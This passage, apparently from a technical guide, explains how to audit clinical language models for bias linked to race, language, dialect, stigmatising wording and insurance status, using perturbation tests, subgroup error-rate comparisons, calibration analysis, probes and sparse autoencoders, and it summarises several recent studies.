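The language of a message can be a proxy for ethnicity or national origin. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that gave Gemini 3.5 Flash similar symptoms in six languages. The model recommended the emergency room in 30 percent of English and Arabic runs and in no Hindi or Japanese runs, though its severity scores stayed between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10. When the model first translated the Japanese message into English, the rate rose to 37 percent, so poor comprehension wasn't the cause.

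Wong's explanation is that the model guesses the patient's country and follows that country's customs. Stating that the patient was in the United States raised the Hindi rate to 73 percent, and placing the English speaker in Mumbai lowered the English rate to zero. Location matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the rates still ranged from 40 percent in English to 97 percent in Chinese when every patient was in the United States. Stating the location, Wong's recommended remedy, would therefore not give speakers of different languages the same advice. The experiment covers one model and one set of symptoms, with 30 runs per condition.

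Dialect can reveal a speaker's race. In an example from *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare* (2024), LLaMA-3 guessed that a speaker was African American and listed "ain't", "gonna" and the person's anger about a leaking apartment as its reasons. Part of the problem may come from training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The reward models often scored texts in African American Language lower than texts in mainstream English, and their scores matched human preferences about 4 percentage points less often for African American Language. The texts weren't medical, so the effect on clinical advice is unknown.

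Patients also differ in how they describe their illness. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices: a clinician's, that of a patient under financial strain, and one shaped by family and tradition. Twelve open models answered 63.5 percent of questions correctly in the clinical voice, 54.6 percent in the financial-strain voice and 53.1 percent in the family-and-tradition voice. In the clinical version of one dementia case, the patient had "no hallucinations", while in the family-and-tradition version the patient denied seeing "phantoms or spirits". With that second wording, most models switched their answer to a form of dementia known for hallucinations.

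The patients' retellings changed the voice, but they were also more than twice as long, usually added clinical details and gave the age as a number only about half the time. In the 106 questions where the age was explicit and the additions were minimal, the average penalty fell from 9.6 points to 6.5. Most of the effect therefore remained, but the study can't show which feature of the patients' speech causes it.

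### Stigmatising wording

Clinicians' wording can also be a proxy. In the Columbia notes, Adam and colleagues found the word "demanding" in the records of 1.2 percent of Black patients and 0.5 percent of white patients. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how such language affects nine models. They wrote neutral cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then replaced up to 21 passages with wording that doubted, blamed or belittled the patient. For example, "Still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'"

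All nine models tended to recommend less intensive care when the wording was stigmatising. A single stigmatising sentence had a significant effect, and more sentences made it larger. The wording also had much more influence than the patient's name, race or sex. Some of the pairs differ in substance, although Huang and colleagues say that only the framing changed. For example, one stigmatising version says the patient "is narcotic dependent", while the neutral version describes eight to ten pain crises a year treated with opioids but doesn't mention dependence. Part of the effect could therefore be a response to new clinical information.

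A rare word contributes little to a gap between groups if its frequency differs by only 0.7 percentage points, even if the word has a large effect. Stigmatising language in general is much more common. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found it in 21.4 percent of note sections drafted by AI and in 24.0 percent after clinicians had edited them. An auditor should measure the share of sections containing such language for each racial group and multiply it by the effect of the whole category.

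Rewriting the text in neutral language before the model answers has had mixed results as a remedy. It halved the penalty for patients' own voices in the experiment by Singh and colleagues. Huang and colleagues had models neutralise stigmatising notes and found that this worked less well than letting the model reason for longer.

### How proxy tests mislead

A proxy may carry real clinical information. People call ambulances partly because they are very ill, so a model that ignored arrival by ambulance might miss a sign of severity. An auditor can check whether patients who arrive by ambulance have worse outcomes than others with the same complaint and vital signs, and whether this holds equally in each group. If their outcomes are no worse, there is no clinical reason for the mention of an ambulance to change the model's output. If their outcomes are worse among white patients but not among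 Black patients, perhaps because the two groups use ambulances for different reasons, a model that adjusts its output in the same way for both will be wrong for one of them.

Wong raises a similar objection about poverty. Sending an uninsured patient to the emergency room could be the better advice, because the patient may be unable to see a specialist next week and an emergency department has to examine anyone who comes. But a ZIP code is weak evidence of one person's access to care, and the headache in Wong's test needed urgent attention whoever had it. On that view, the model's error was sending too few of the richer patients to the emergency room. It helps to ask the model separately how dangerous the symptoms are and where the patient should go, because access to care can justify a different answer only to the second question.

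Proxies may also interact, so adding up their separate gaps gives the right total only if each proxy's effect does not depend on the others. *Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail for stated identities. Describing a patient as homosexual lowered one biomedical model's accuracy by 2.4 points and describing the patient as Catholic lowered it by 1.1, but using both descriptions lowered it by 5.6. In another model, describing the patient as homosexual lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, but adding the Catholic description reduced the drop to 5.1. An auditor should therefore also test proxies that usually occur together, such as a poor neighbourhood, no regular doctor and Medicaid, by changing them all at once.

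Changing one proxy alone can produce an implausible patient. In one of Zhang's sentences, the patient arrived within ten minutes of the first symptoms, which makes no sense for someone who has been coughing for a week. A model may react to the contradiction instead of the proxy. The auditor can avoid this by using only combinations that occur in real records, but will sometimes have to change several details at once and be unable to tell which one mattered. For the man with chest pain, the auditor can plausibly change "arrived by car" to "arrived by ambulance" and nothing else, but a wealthy postcode would be implausible if he still lived in public housing.

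## Comparing outcomes across patient groups

Comparing outcomes across real patient groups can reveal the effect of a proxy for race, sex or insurance status that nobody thought to test. The comparison also reflects real differences in illness, so most of the effort goes into interpreting the result.

### Running the comparison

The auditor starts with a sample of the kind of patients the hospital will use the model on, such as everyone who came to the emergency department with chest pain in one year. A sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients makes a rare disease easier to study, but it distorts how often the model flags people and how often its flags are right.

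The auditor then picks a reference outcome, meaning the condition the model should have detected. For chest pain this could be a heart attack within 30 days. The outcome should depend as little as possible on the staff decisions that the hospital suspects of bias. The last choice is the threshold at which the hospital acts, such as triage level 2. The auditor should fix all three before seeing any results, and then calculate these measures for each group:

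| Measure | Calculation | What a gap may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged patients ÷ all patients | One group gets more of the service |
| True positive rate | Flagged patients with the condition ÷ all patients with it | More sick people in one group go without care |
| False positive rate | Flagged patients without the condition ÷ all patients without it | More healthy people in one group have needless tests |
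| Positive predictive value | Flagged patients with the condition ÷ all flagged patients | A flag is less reliable for one group |
| Calibration | Share of patients with the condition at each predicted risk | The same score goes with more illness in one group |

The share of missed cases is 1 minus the true positive rate. A model satisfies "equal opportunity" if its true positive rate is the same for every group, and "equalised odds" if its false positive rate is also the same. A model that gives only a triage level has no risk score to calibrate, but the auditor can still compare the share of patients at each level who turn out to be seriously ill in each group.

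Every figure needs a confidence interval. If a model catches 8 of 10 heart attacks in Black women, the 95 percent interval for its true positive rate runs from about 49 to 94 percent. If it catches 80 of 100, the interval runs from 71 to 87 percent. The width depends on the number of patients who have the condition, so a sample of 2,000 Black women with chest pain may include only a few dozen heart attacks to estimate the rate from.

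Looking at race and sex separately can hide a gap. Suppose 100 people in each of four groups had a heart attack, and the model caught 70 of the Black women, 90 of the Black men, 90 of the white women and 70 of the white men. Its true positive rate would be 80 percent for Black patients, white patients, women and men, yet it would miss three times as many Black women as Black men. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, therefore recommends choosing combined groups in advance and checking error rates, calibration and the consequences for patients in each. *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem* reports that its author's team trained models to equalise error rates across racial groups, and that even where this narrowed the main gaps, disparities remained across combinations of race, sex and age.

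### The risk algorithm that had no race input

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared patient groups and found a fault that changing a patient's recorded race could not have revealed. The study examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year.

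The data came from 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they were above the 97th percentile of risk, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm used insurance claims data, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, drugs and past costs, but its developer had deliberately left out race.

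At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the proportion of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically identify from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

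The cause was the label, the quantity the developer had trained the algorithm to predict. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted the next year's medical costs. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, even though everyone in the study had insurance. By predicting costs, the algorithm therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination all reduced the care Black patients received.

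Swapping a patient's race would not have changed the score, because the algorithm did not take race as an input. Lowering a patient's past costs would have lowered the score, but a good cost predictor should respond that way. The problem became visible only when the researchers compared the scores with a measure of health that the algorithm had not been trained to predict.

They then trained three new algorithms on the same kinds of data, again without race. When the label was total cost, 14.1 percent of patients in the highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0 percent when the label was avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7 percent when it was active chronic conditions. These figures are more realistic than the 46.5 percent, which came from a simulation that took each patient's level of illness as known. Doctors' judgement did little to correct the original scores.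 Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, and the share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. They planned to build this into a later version. Other researchers have since tried to catch such problems before a model is built. For example, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called AEquity that looks for bias in a health dataset using learning curves, which track how performance improves with more data.

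A biased label can also distort an audit of a language model. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have heart attacks, and staff diagnose 90 in group A and 60 in group B. A model that flags exactly the patients whom staff diagnosed will appear to miss nobody, although it has missed 10 people in A and 40 in B. An auditor may notice these missed cases by also checking an outcome that staff influence less, such as death or a later emergency admission.

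### A large gap from a perfectly calibrated model

A model can show a gap between groups without being at fault. Suppose a model assigns each patient a risk of either 60 percent or 10 percent, and both figures are exactly right in both groups. It flags every patient at 60 percent and none at 10 percent, and it never uses group membership.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 60% risk, flagged | 400 | 100 |
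| Patients at 10% risk, not flagged | 600 | 900 |
| Patients with the condition | 300 | 150 |
| Of these, flagged | 240 | 60 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 22.9% | 4.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 87% |

The model misses 20 percent of cases in group A and 60 percent in group B, even though it makes the same decision for any two patients with the same risk, regardless of group. The gap arises because a larger share of group B's cases occur among people who individually looked unlikely to be ill. An auditor who saw only the miss rates would probably conclude that the model was biased against group B.

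Differing base rates, meaning differences in how common the condition is, make some gap of this kind unavoidable. If *p* is the share of a group with the condition, TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value, then

FPR = TPR × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

If two groups have the same PPV and different values of *p*, their true and false positive rates can't both be equal unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes the consequences in a dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, accused it of racial discrimination because its error rates differed by race. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for every race, which can be true even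 when error rates differ.

To make the rates match by catching 80 percent of cases in group B, the hospital would have to find 60 more, which means flagging 600 of the people at 10 percent risk. It would refuse the same service to people in group A at the same risk, and only 17 percent of the flags in group B would be correct. *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* (2026) warns of this trade-off in a real text classifier, where equalising error rates can shift the disparity to precision (positive predictive value).

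Calibration doesn't rule out a problem with the model. The 900 people in group B at 10 percent risk might really be 100 people at 60 percent and 800 at 3.75 percent, whom the model couldn't tell apart because their records lacked a test result. Their average risk would still be 10 percent, so the model would still be calibrated. With the test result, the model would also flag those 100 people and catch 120 of the 150 cases, or 80 percent. The same table can result from a group with truly different risks or a group whose doctors ordered fewer tests. An auditor can distinguish the two by checking which information is missing from each group's records.

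### How to read a subgroup gap

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) give the most useful current guidance in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They examined several ways in which groups can differ and found that, in each case, even the best possible predictor could perform better for some groups than for others. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the differences lie in the populations. They recommend publishing the usual results for each group alongside a controlled comparison, and stating the auditor's assumptions about why the groups differ.

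The controlled comparison estimates how the model would perform on the whole population if that population had the group's mix of some characteristic. In the example, 500 of all 2,000 patients are at 60 percent risk. To match group B, where the share is 10 percent, the auditor counts each high-risk patient as 0.4 patients and each low-risk patient as 1.2. The 300 cases the model caught then count as 120, and the 150 it missed count as 180. The true positive rate becomes 40 percent, the same as in group B, so the mix of risk scores accounts for the whole gap.

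The right characteristic to control for depends on the cause of the difference:

| Control for | When this should remove the gap |
|---|---|
| Clinical facts in the input | The same facts imply the same risk in every group |
| The condition itself | The condition is more common in one group but looks the same in all of them |
| The model's risk score | The score is equally well calibrated in every group |

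The first two usually require that the model not use group membership, which perturbation tests can help check. A gap that remains after the appropriate control deserves investigation, but if the gap disappears, that is weaker evidence, because a bad model can also pass, as Pfohl and colleagues show. For example, a model that ignored half the relevant facts for every patient could still treat patients with identical facts identically.

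Comparing groups is also harder with language models because clinical notes often reveal a patient's race. If two groups' notes have almost nothing in common, reweighting the population to match one group's notes just selects that same group, and the comparison will find no difference whatever the model does. Controlling for a short list of clinical facts, such as complaint, age and vital signs, is safer than controlling for everything in the text.

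Pfohl and colleagues assume in their guidance that accurate prediction benefits patients in every group. This assumption is reasonable for detecting heart attacks, but the 2019 study showed that it is not for predicting costs.

### Patients missing from the data

A group comparison covers only the people whose outcomes reach the hospital's records. Suppose a model wrongly sends home 100 heart attack patients from each of two groups. In group A, 80 return to the same hospital, but only 40 do in group B, where more people are uninsured, and the rest of group B go elsewhere or die at home. The records will show twice as many mistakes in group A. Adding more patients from the same source won't correct this, and reweighting can correct it only if the auditor knows how patients dropped out of the records. Death registers and other hospitals' records can recover some of the missing outcomes.

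Sometimes auditors have the outcomes but can't link them to patient groups. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (2026) couldn't test its models by sex or ethnicity because the organisations that controlled the data didn't allow documents to be linked to patients.

Race is also often missing or out of date in health records, and the gaps aren't random. Dropping patients with no recorded race can therefore remove a group that the model treats differently. Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, kept these patients as a separate group at one hospital. All four models in the comparison flagged patients with no recorded race less often than other patients, by 3 to 11 percentage points.

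### Filling in race by inference

Auditors who lack race data sometimes infer it from names and addresses. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the racial make-up of people with a given surname with where members of each race live. If *r* is a race, *s* a surname and *g* an area, then

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) ∝ P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*)

A newer version adds first names. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested it on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Of the people it labelled Black, 73.9 percent were Black, but it labelled 32 percent of all Black voters white.

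Such errors mix the groups together. Suppose a medical model misses 30 percent of cases among Black patients and 20 percent among white patients. If the labels were wrong at the rates in North Carolina, and the mislabelled patients were otherwise typical of their race, the auditor would measure about 27.7 and 21.1 percent, a gap of less than 7 points instead of 10.

In practice, the mislabelled people aren't typical of their groups. Using self-reported race, Xin and colleagues found that Black voters would pay $2.66 more a month for car insurance than white voters. If the mislabelled people had been typical, mixing the groups would have reduced the difference to $1.71. With inferred race it was $3.42, which overstates the gap by 29 percent. The likely reason is that the method uses a person's neighbourhood to guess race, so it tends to label Black people in mostly white areas as white, and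 the neighbourhood also affects the price.

Insurance prices are an extreme case, because the researchers assigned each voter an average price based only on ZIP code, age and sex. Medical outcomes depend on many other factors, so the distortion could be smaller or in the opposite direction. The safest remedy is to ask a sample of patients to report their race and measure how often the inference is wrong in each group and area. Having a language model infer race from the clinical notes is riskier, because the audited model reads the same notes, and text that causes errors in one model may also affect the other.

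### Recent results from clinical language models

Few studies have evaluated language models by patient group on real records, and most are small. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested whether models could predict type 2 diabetes from notes that doctors wrote before the diagnosis. Their fine-tuned model was a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, trained to answer only "true" or "false". They tested it on 712 patients from a private hospital and 291 from MIMIC-IV. The table gives the difference between each group and all other patients, in percentage points.

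| Group | Private hospital: flagged | Private hospital: true cases caught | MIMIC-IV: flagged | MIMIC-IV: true cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +3 | +6 | +2 | +19 |
| Black patients | +4 | +6 | +12 | +16 |
| White patients | −3 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| Asian patients | Not reported | Not reported | −31 | −32 |

In MIMIC-IV, the model flagged women and men at almost the same rate but detected a much larger share of the true cases among women. Comparing selection rates alone would have missed this difference. Chaturvedi and colleagues had matched patients with and without diabetes on age, sex and race, so each group had roughly the same share of true cases. Differing base rates are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but diabetes may have been easier to recognise in the women's notes.

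Chance is harder to rule out. Only 147 of the MIMIC-IV patients had diabetes, so even if half of them were women, the margin of error on the 19-point gap would be about 16 points either way. Another system, in which a small model checked the reasoning of a larger Llama model, caught 10 points fewer of the women's cases than of the men's, which is well within that margin. The gap for Asian patients is large, but they were the smallest racial group.

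Because of the matching, the selection rates also don't show how often the model would flag patients in a clinic, where far fewer than half have diabetes. The differences between hospitals were at least as large as most of those between groups. The fine-tuned model identified 79 percent of cases at the private hospital and 47 percent in MIMIC-IV.

*Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* (2026) reports more even results for a simpler task, reading symptoms from the notes of patients with an implanted nerve stimulator. Llama 3.3 70B had a precision of 0.95 for both men and women, with intervals from about 0.91 to 0.97. Precision doesn't count missed symptoms, so this result covers only false alarms. A much smaller Llama model's F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, was 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients. A second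 test set had only one Asian and two Black patients, too few to compare results by race, and the researchers call their whole equity analysis exploratory.

These studies show that a hospital can't rely on another hospital's results, and that it should count the true cases in each group before starting an audit. They don't establish that clinical language models generally perform worse for any particular group.

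### Equal accuracy, unequal care

Accuracy counts missed cases and false alarms equally. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 patients in each of two groups. In group A, it misses 10 cases and raises 90 false alarms, while in group B it misses 90 cases and raises 10 false alarms. Accuracy is 90 percent in both groups, but nine times as many sick people go without treatment in group B. Even if both types of error were equally common in the two groups, one group could suffer more harm if its errors were more severe, since missing a heart attack is worse than missing a strained muscle.

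Care also depends on what clinicians do with the prediction. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in young children with a fever. If the estimated risk is 2 percent or more, staff should take a urine sample through a catheter. The 2018 version used race as an input, which the 2022 version replaced with the length of the fever and any history of infection.

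The new version cut the gap in true positive rates between Black and other children from 0.44 to 0.14. Among the 112 Black children in the test, it newly recommended a catheter for 27 and withdrew the recommendation for 7. Among the 180 other children, it added 8 recommendations and withdrew 35. The researchers also estimated how well each child would fare under each version, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average barely changed. The gap between the groups fell from 0.015 to 0.007, but this change wasn't statistically significant.

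The gap in outcomes roughly halved with fairer predictions, and the test may have been too small to confirm the change, so the evidence doesn't fully support Anderson and colleagues' conclusion that fairer predictions didn't produce fairer outcomes. Their scale measured only money, such as $900 or $1,300 for an emergency visit and about $4 for antibiotics. It left out the discomfort of a catheter and lasting harm from an untreated infection, which a parent would care about most. A hospital could get better evidence by recording which children had a catheter, whose infections staff missed and how each child recovered, then comparing the results by race.

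## Finding protected attributes in the model's internal features

Group comparisons and perturbation tests examine only the model's answers. An auditor who has the model's weights can also examine the activations that produce those answers. This can show what the model associates with race, sex or insurance status, including associations that nobody thought to test.

### Training a probe

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts an attribute from activations. To build one for race, the auditor runs a large set of notes through the model, saves the activations at one layer and pairs them with each patient's recorded race. Every token has its own list of activations, so the auditor first reduces them to one list per note, for example by averaging. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each number in the list. If **h** is the list, **w** the weights and *b* a constant,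 the probe's estimate is

P(Black | **h**) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(**w**·**h** + *b*)])

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise the patients it learned from, so the auditor has to test it on others.

The usual score is again the AUROC, here the chance that the probe gives a random Black patient a higher estimate than a random white patient, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.72 means that the probe puts 72 of every 100 such pairs in the right order. The share of patients the probe classifies correctly is a different measure, because it also depends on the cut-off and on how many patients belong to each group.

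A high AUROC is unsurprising when the notes themselves contain clues to the protected attribute. Adam and colleagues reached 0.83 using only the words of redacted notes, and a model that has read those words will probably retain much of the same information. A plain probe also gives only a single score, so the auditor can't tell whether the probe picked up a label, a disease or a neighbourhood.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

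A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites activations as components that people can often label, called internal features. Its encoder turns the few thousand activations for one token into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original activations from that list. In a standard version,

**z** = ReLU(**W**<sub>enc</sub>**h** + **b**<sub>enc</sub>)

**ĥ** = **W**<sub>dec</sub>**z** + **b**<sub>dec</sub>

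where **z** is the list of features, **ĥ** is the reconstruction, each **W** and **b** consists of learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the λ term penalises every active feature according to its size. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) justify this design by noting that a large body of text covers a huge number of concepts, but any one sentence involves only a few. A sentence about the man with chest pain might activate features for heart symptoms, blood pressure and race, and leave those for poetry or tax law at zero. Nobody chooses the concepts beforehand, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

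Every layer needs its own autoencoder. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* estimates that the computing to train one costs roughly $1,000 to $4,000 at March 2026 prices, and well over $10,000 for a project that compares several sizes and settings. For some open models, an auditor can avoid this cost by downloading autoencoders that other researchers have trained.

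### From hospital notes to a shortlist of features

Ahsan and Wallace used ready-made autoencoders from the Gemma Scope collection to look for features related to race in two sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model. They ran discharge summaries from MIMIC-III through the model, one for each adult patient who had reported being Black or white. They then converted the activations at a middle layer into about 16,000 features per token.

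They then kept only the highest value that each feature reached anywhere in the note. With two features and invented values, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Heart-symptom feature | Race feature |
|---|---|---|
| "African" | 0 | 3.0 |
| "American" | 0 | 9.1 |
| "chest" | 4.0 | 0 |
| "pain" | 6.3 | 0 |
| Maximum for the note | 6.3 | 9.1 |

Taking each feature's maximum value across a note preserves brief mentions that an average might hide. But a longer note gives every feature more chances to reach a high value. If one group's notes tend to be longer, some features will appear to predict the group when they mostly reflect length, so an auditor should also compare notes of similar length.

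Next, Ahsan and Wallace trained a logistic regression to predict race from these maxima, using a penalty that sets most of the weights to exactly zero and leaves a shortlist of features. When two features carry nearly the same information, this kind of penalty often keeps one and drops the other, so a feature missing from the shortlist may still be related to race.

The feature with the largest weight in each model concerned African-American ethnicity. The next four were much less obvious. In the larger model, they concerned family relationships, numbers such as dosages and times, general medical terms, and descriptions of a patient as "interactive". These features might reflect differences in illness, in how staff write about patients, or in the format of the notes, but the shortlist doesn't show which.

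### What else activated the race feature

The race feature alone separated Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.72 in the 9-billion-parameter model. Only 4.3 percent of the notes stated the patient's race, which Ahsan and Wallace cite as a reason the task isn't trivial.

How much the 4.3 percent proves depends on the mix of patients. Suppose the feature were active only when a note explicitly called the patient Black, and *m* is the share of Black patients' notes that do so. Those notes would win every comparison and the rest would tie, so

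AUROC = *m* + (1 − *m*)/2 = 0.5 + *m*/2

If half the patients were Black and every mention of race occurred in their notes, *m* would be 8.6 percent and the AUROC only 0.54. If a tenth of the patients were Black, *m* could be as high as 43 percent and the AUROC 0.71. Explicit labels could therefore account for much of the result in a mostly white sample. An auditor can find out by removing the notes that state race and recalculating the AUROC.

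The passages that activated the feature most strongly are better evidence that it responds to more than its label describes. Some contained "Black" or "African-American". Others mentioned preterm labour or high blood pressure in pregnancy, which are more common among Black patients. But the feature also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds, imprisonment and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. One of the passages that activated it most strongly was about a woman whose son was in prison, so the feature responded to a fact about a relative.

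In some of these passages, the feature may be responding to an earlier mention of race rather than to cocaine. Activations at the word "cocaine" also depend on the preceding text, so a first line that calls the patient African-American might still activate the feature several sentences later. An auditor can check this by running the cocaine sentence alone, and then again after a first line that calls the patient white. The passages were also chosen because they activate the feature most strongly, so they don't show how often it responds to cocaine across all notes.

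### Labelling the features again on clinical text

An auditor can't rely on the labels that come with a ready-made autoencoder, because they are usually based on general internet text. One feature in the smaller Gemma model was labeled as vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in hospital notes it responded to replacements of heart valves and tubes, because the underlying concept was replacing a part. Another was labeled as highway development, but in clinical text it responded to blood flow and dialysis. The word "bypass" occurs in both settings.

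Ahsan and Wallace therefore relabelled the features with a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B. They gave it the ten passages that activated a feature most and ten that did not activate it, and asked for a description. To grade the description, they had a model use it to predict which passages in a new set would activate the feature. The new set included passages with weak and moderate activation, because a description based only on the strongest examples may fit only those.

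Even the new labels can omit or misdescribe what an auditor is looking for. The clinical description of the race feature in the smaller model mentions only the term "African-American", so an auditor who read it but skipped the passages would have missed their references to cocaine and prison. In the larger model, Ahsan and Wallace found by manual checking that a feature labelled as Russian ethnicity or language responded to ethnicities in general.

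Human experts are only a partial solution because they may disagree. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* gives the example of a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", which one physician might label "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". The paper recommends keeping every reviewer's label and reporting how often the reviewers agreed. An audit should include the passages with the labels so that other people can check the labels.

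### Why discovery suits these tools best

A perturbation test that swaps "Black" for "white" can measure the effect of those words, but an auditor may need to read the passages that activate a race feature to notice that imprisonment might act as a proxy for race. The auditor can then return to perturbation, adding "released from prison last year" to the chest-pain case and comparing the result with that of adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

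Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are best at this kind of discovery and less useful when researchers already know which concept they want. They cite Kantamneni and colleagues, who tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features did no better than those trained directly on the activations. In AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts, at least four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected concepts better than the autoencoder did. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. The team also shifted its focus from reverse-engineering models to practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

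The results are probably poor because reconstruction is imperfect. The autoencoder's features lack any information it fails to reconstruct, but a classifier trained directly on the activations can still use that information. Race, sex and insurance status are known concepts, so an auditor who only wants to find out whether a model encodes them should use a plain probe.

In discovery, the concept is the result instead of the starting point. Peng and colleagues describe a method that selects the features that best predict an outcome, such as how many readers click on a headline, and then labels them. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than word counts, topic models or asking a language model. Labeling mistakes also do less damage in discovery, because an auditor can test the hypothesis without using the feature again. For example, if a feature is labeled as imprisonment,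 the auditor can search the notes for mentions of prison and run the test on those. If the label was wrong, the test will probably fail.

An auditor could apply the same method to the results of a perturbation test by looking for features that predict in which cases the model's output changes when the race label is changed. This might reveal, for example, that the label matters mainly in notes about substance use. It would also help detect opposite effects that cancel out in the average, by suggesting which groups of cases to test separately.

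Peng and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the most important problems may involve known concepts. This objection has some force for medical audits, where the law names the protected attributes. The associations that Ahsan and Wallace found are also familiar stereotypes, and a clinician who had read about bias in medical notes might have listed cocaine and prison without access to the model. But the clinician's list wouldn't show that a particular model links those topics to race.

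### Features that split or merge concepts

One concept can be spread over several features. Ahsan and Wallace searched the new labels for race and ethnicity and found seven relevant features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. In the smaller model, separate features responded to "African" as a description of ethnicity, to African-American ethnicity and to the term "African-American". An auditor who measures only one of these features may underestimate how much the model encodes about race and ethnicity.

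A feature can also combine unrelated concepts. Ahsan and Wallace couldn't find a middle-layer feature that responded only to white people. The candidates responded to the word "white" in any sense, including "white blood cell", so the researchers had to look in later layers for a usable one. A middle-layer feature might have reflected how often doctors ordered blood counts.

The results also depend on the choice of autoencoder and patient notes. The Gemma Scope autoencoders were trained on the original Gemma models, but Ahsan and Wallace applied them to versions that Google had trained further to follow instructions. An autoencoder of a different size, or for a different layer, might split race among its features differently. All the notes came from one hospital, and all the patients were Black or white.

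Some researchers question whether an autoencoder is necessary. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that a model's neurons, the individual units inside its layers, are sparse and can be explained by short descriptions. Researchers had long considered neurons too mixed in meaning to study directly. If the finding holds for medical models, auditors could avoid training an autoencoder and losing information in the process.

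### Race and ethnicity cues in three open models

In a January 2026 study, Hu and colleagues examined neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For clinical data, they used sentences from MIMIC-III notes in which annotators had marked references to race and ethnicity. The researchers trained one probe on direct mentions and another on indirect ones, such as a patient's language or country of origin.

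To interpret a probe, they treated its weights for each group as a direction and calculated which words that direction makes more likely. They then searched the last four layers for neurons whose output pointed in a similar direction.

Direct and indirect mentions produced different vocabularies. The directions for Black patients produced words such as "African" and "black" with direct mentions, but "Haiti" and "Caribbean" with indirect ones. An auditor who looked only for a feature that responds to the word "Black" could therefore miss the part of the model that responds to a patient's country of birth. Some neurons were also associated with racism and its history, including one in Qwen linked to "racist", "Harlem" and "segregation", and others linked to slavery.

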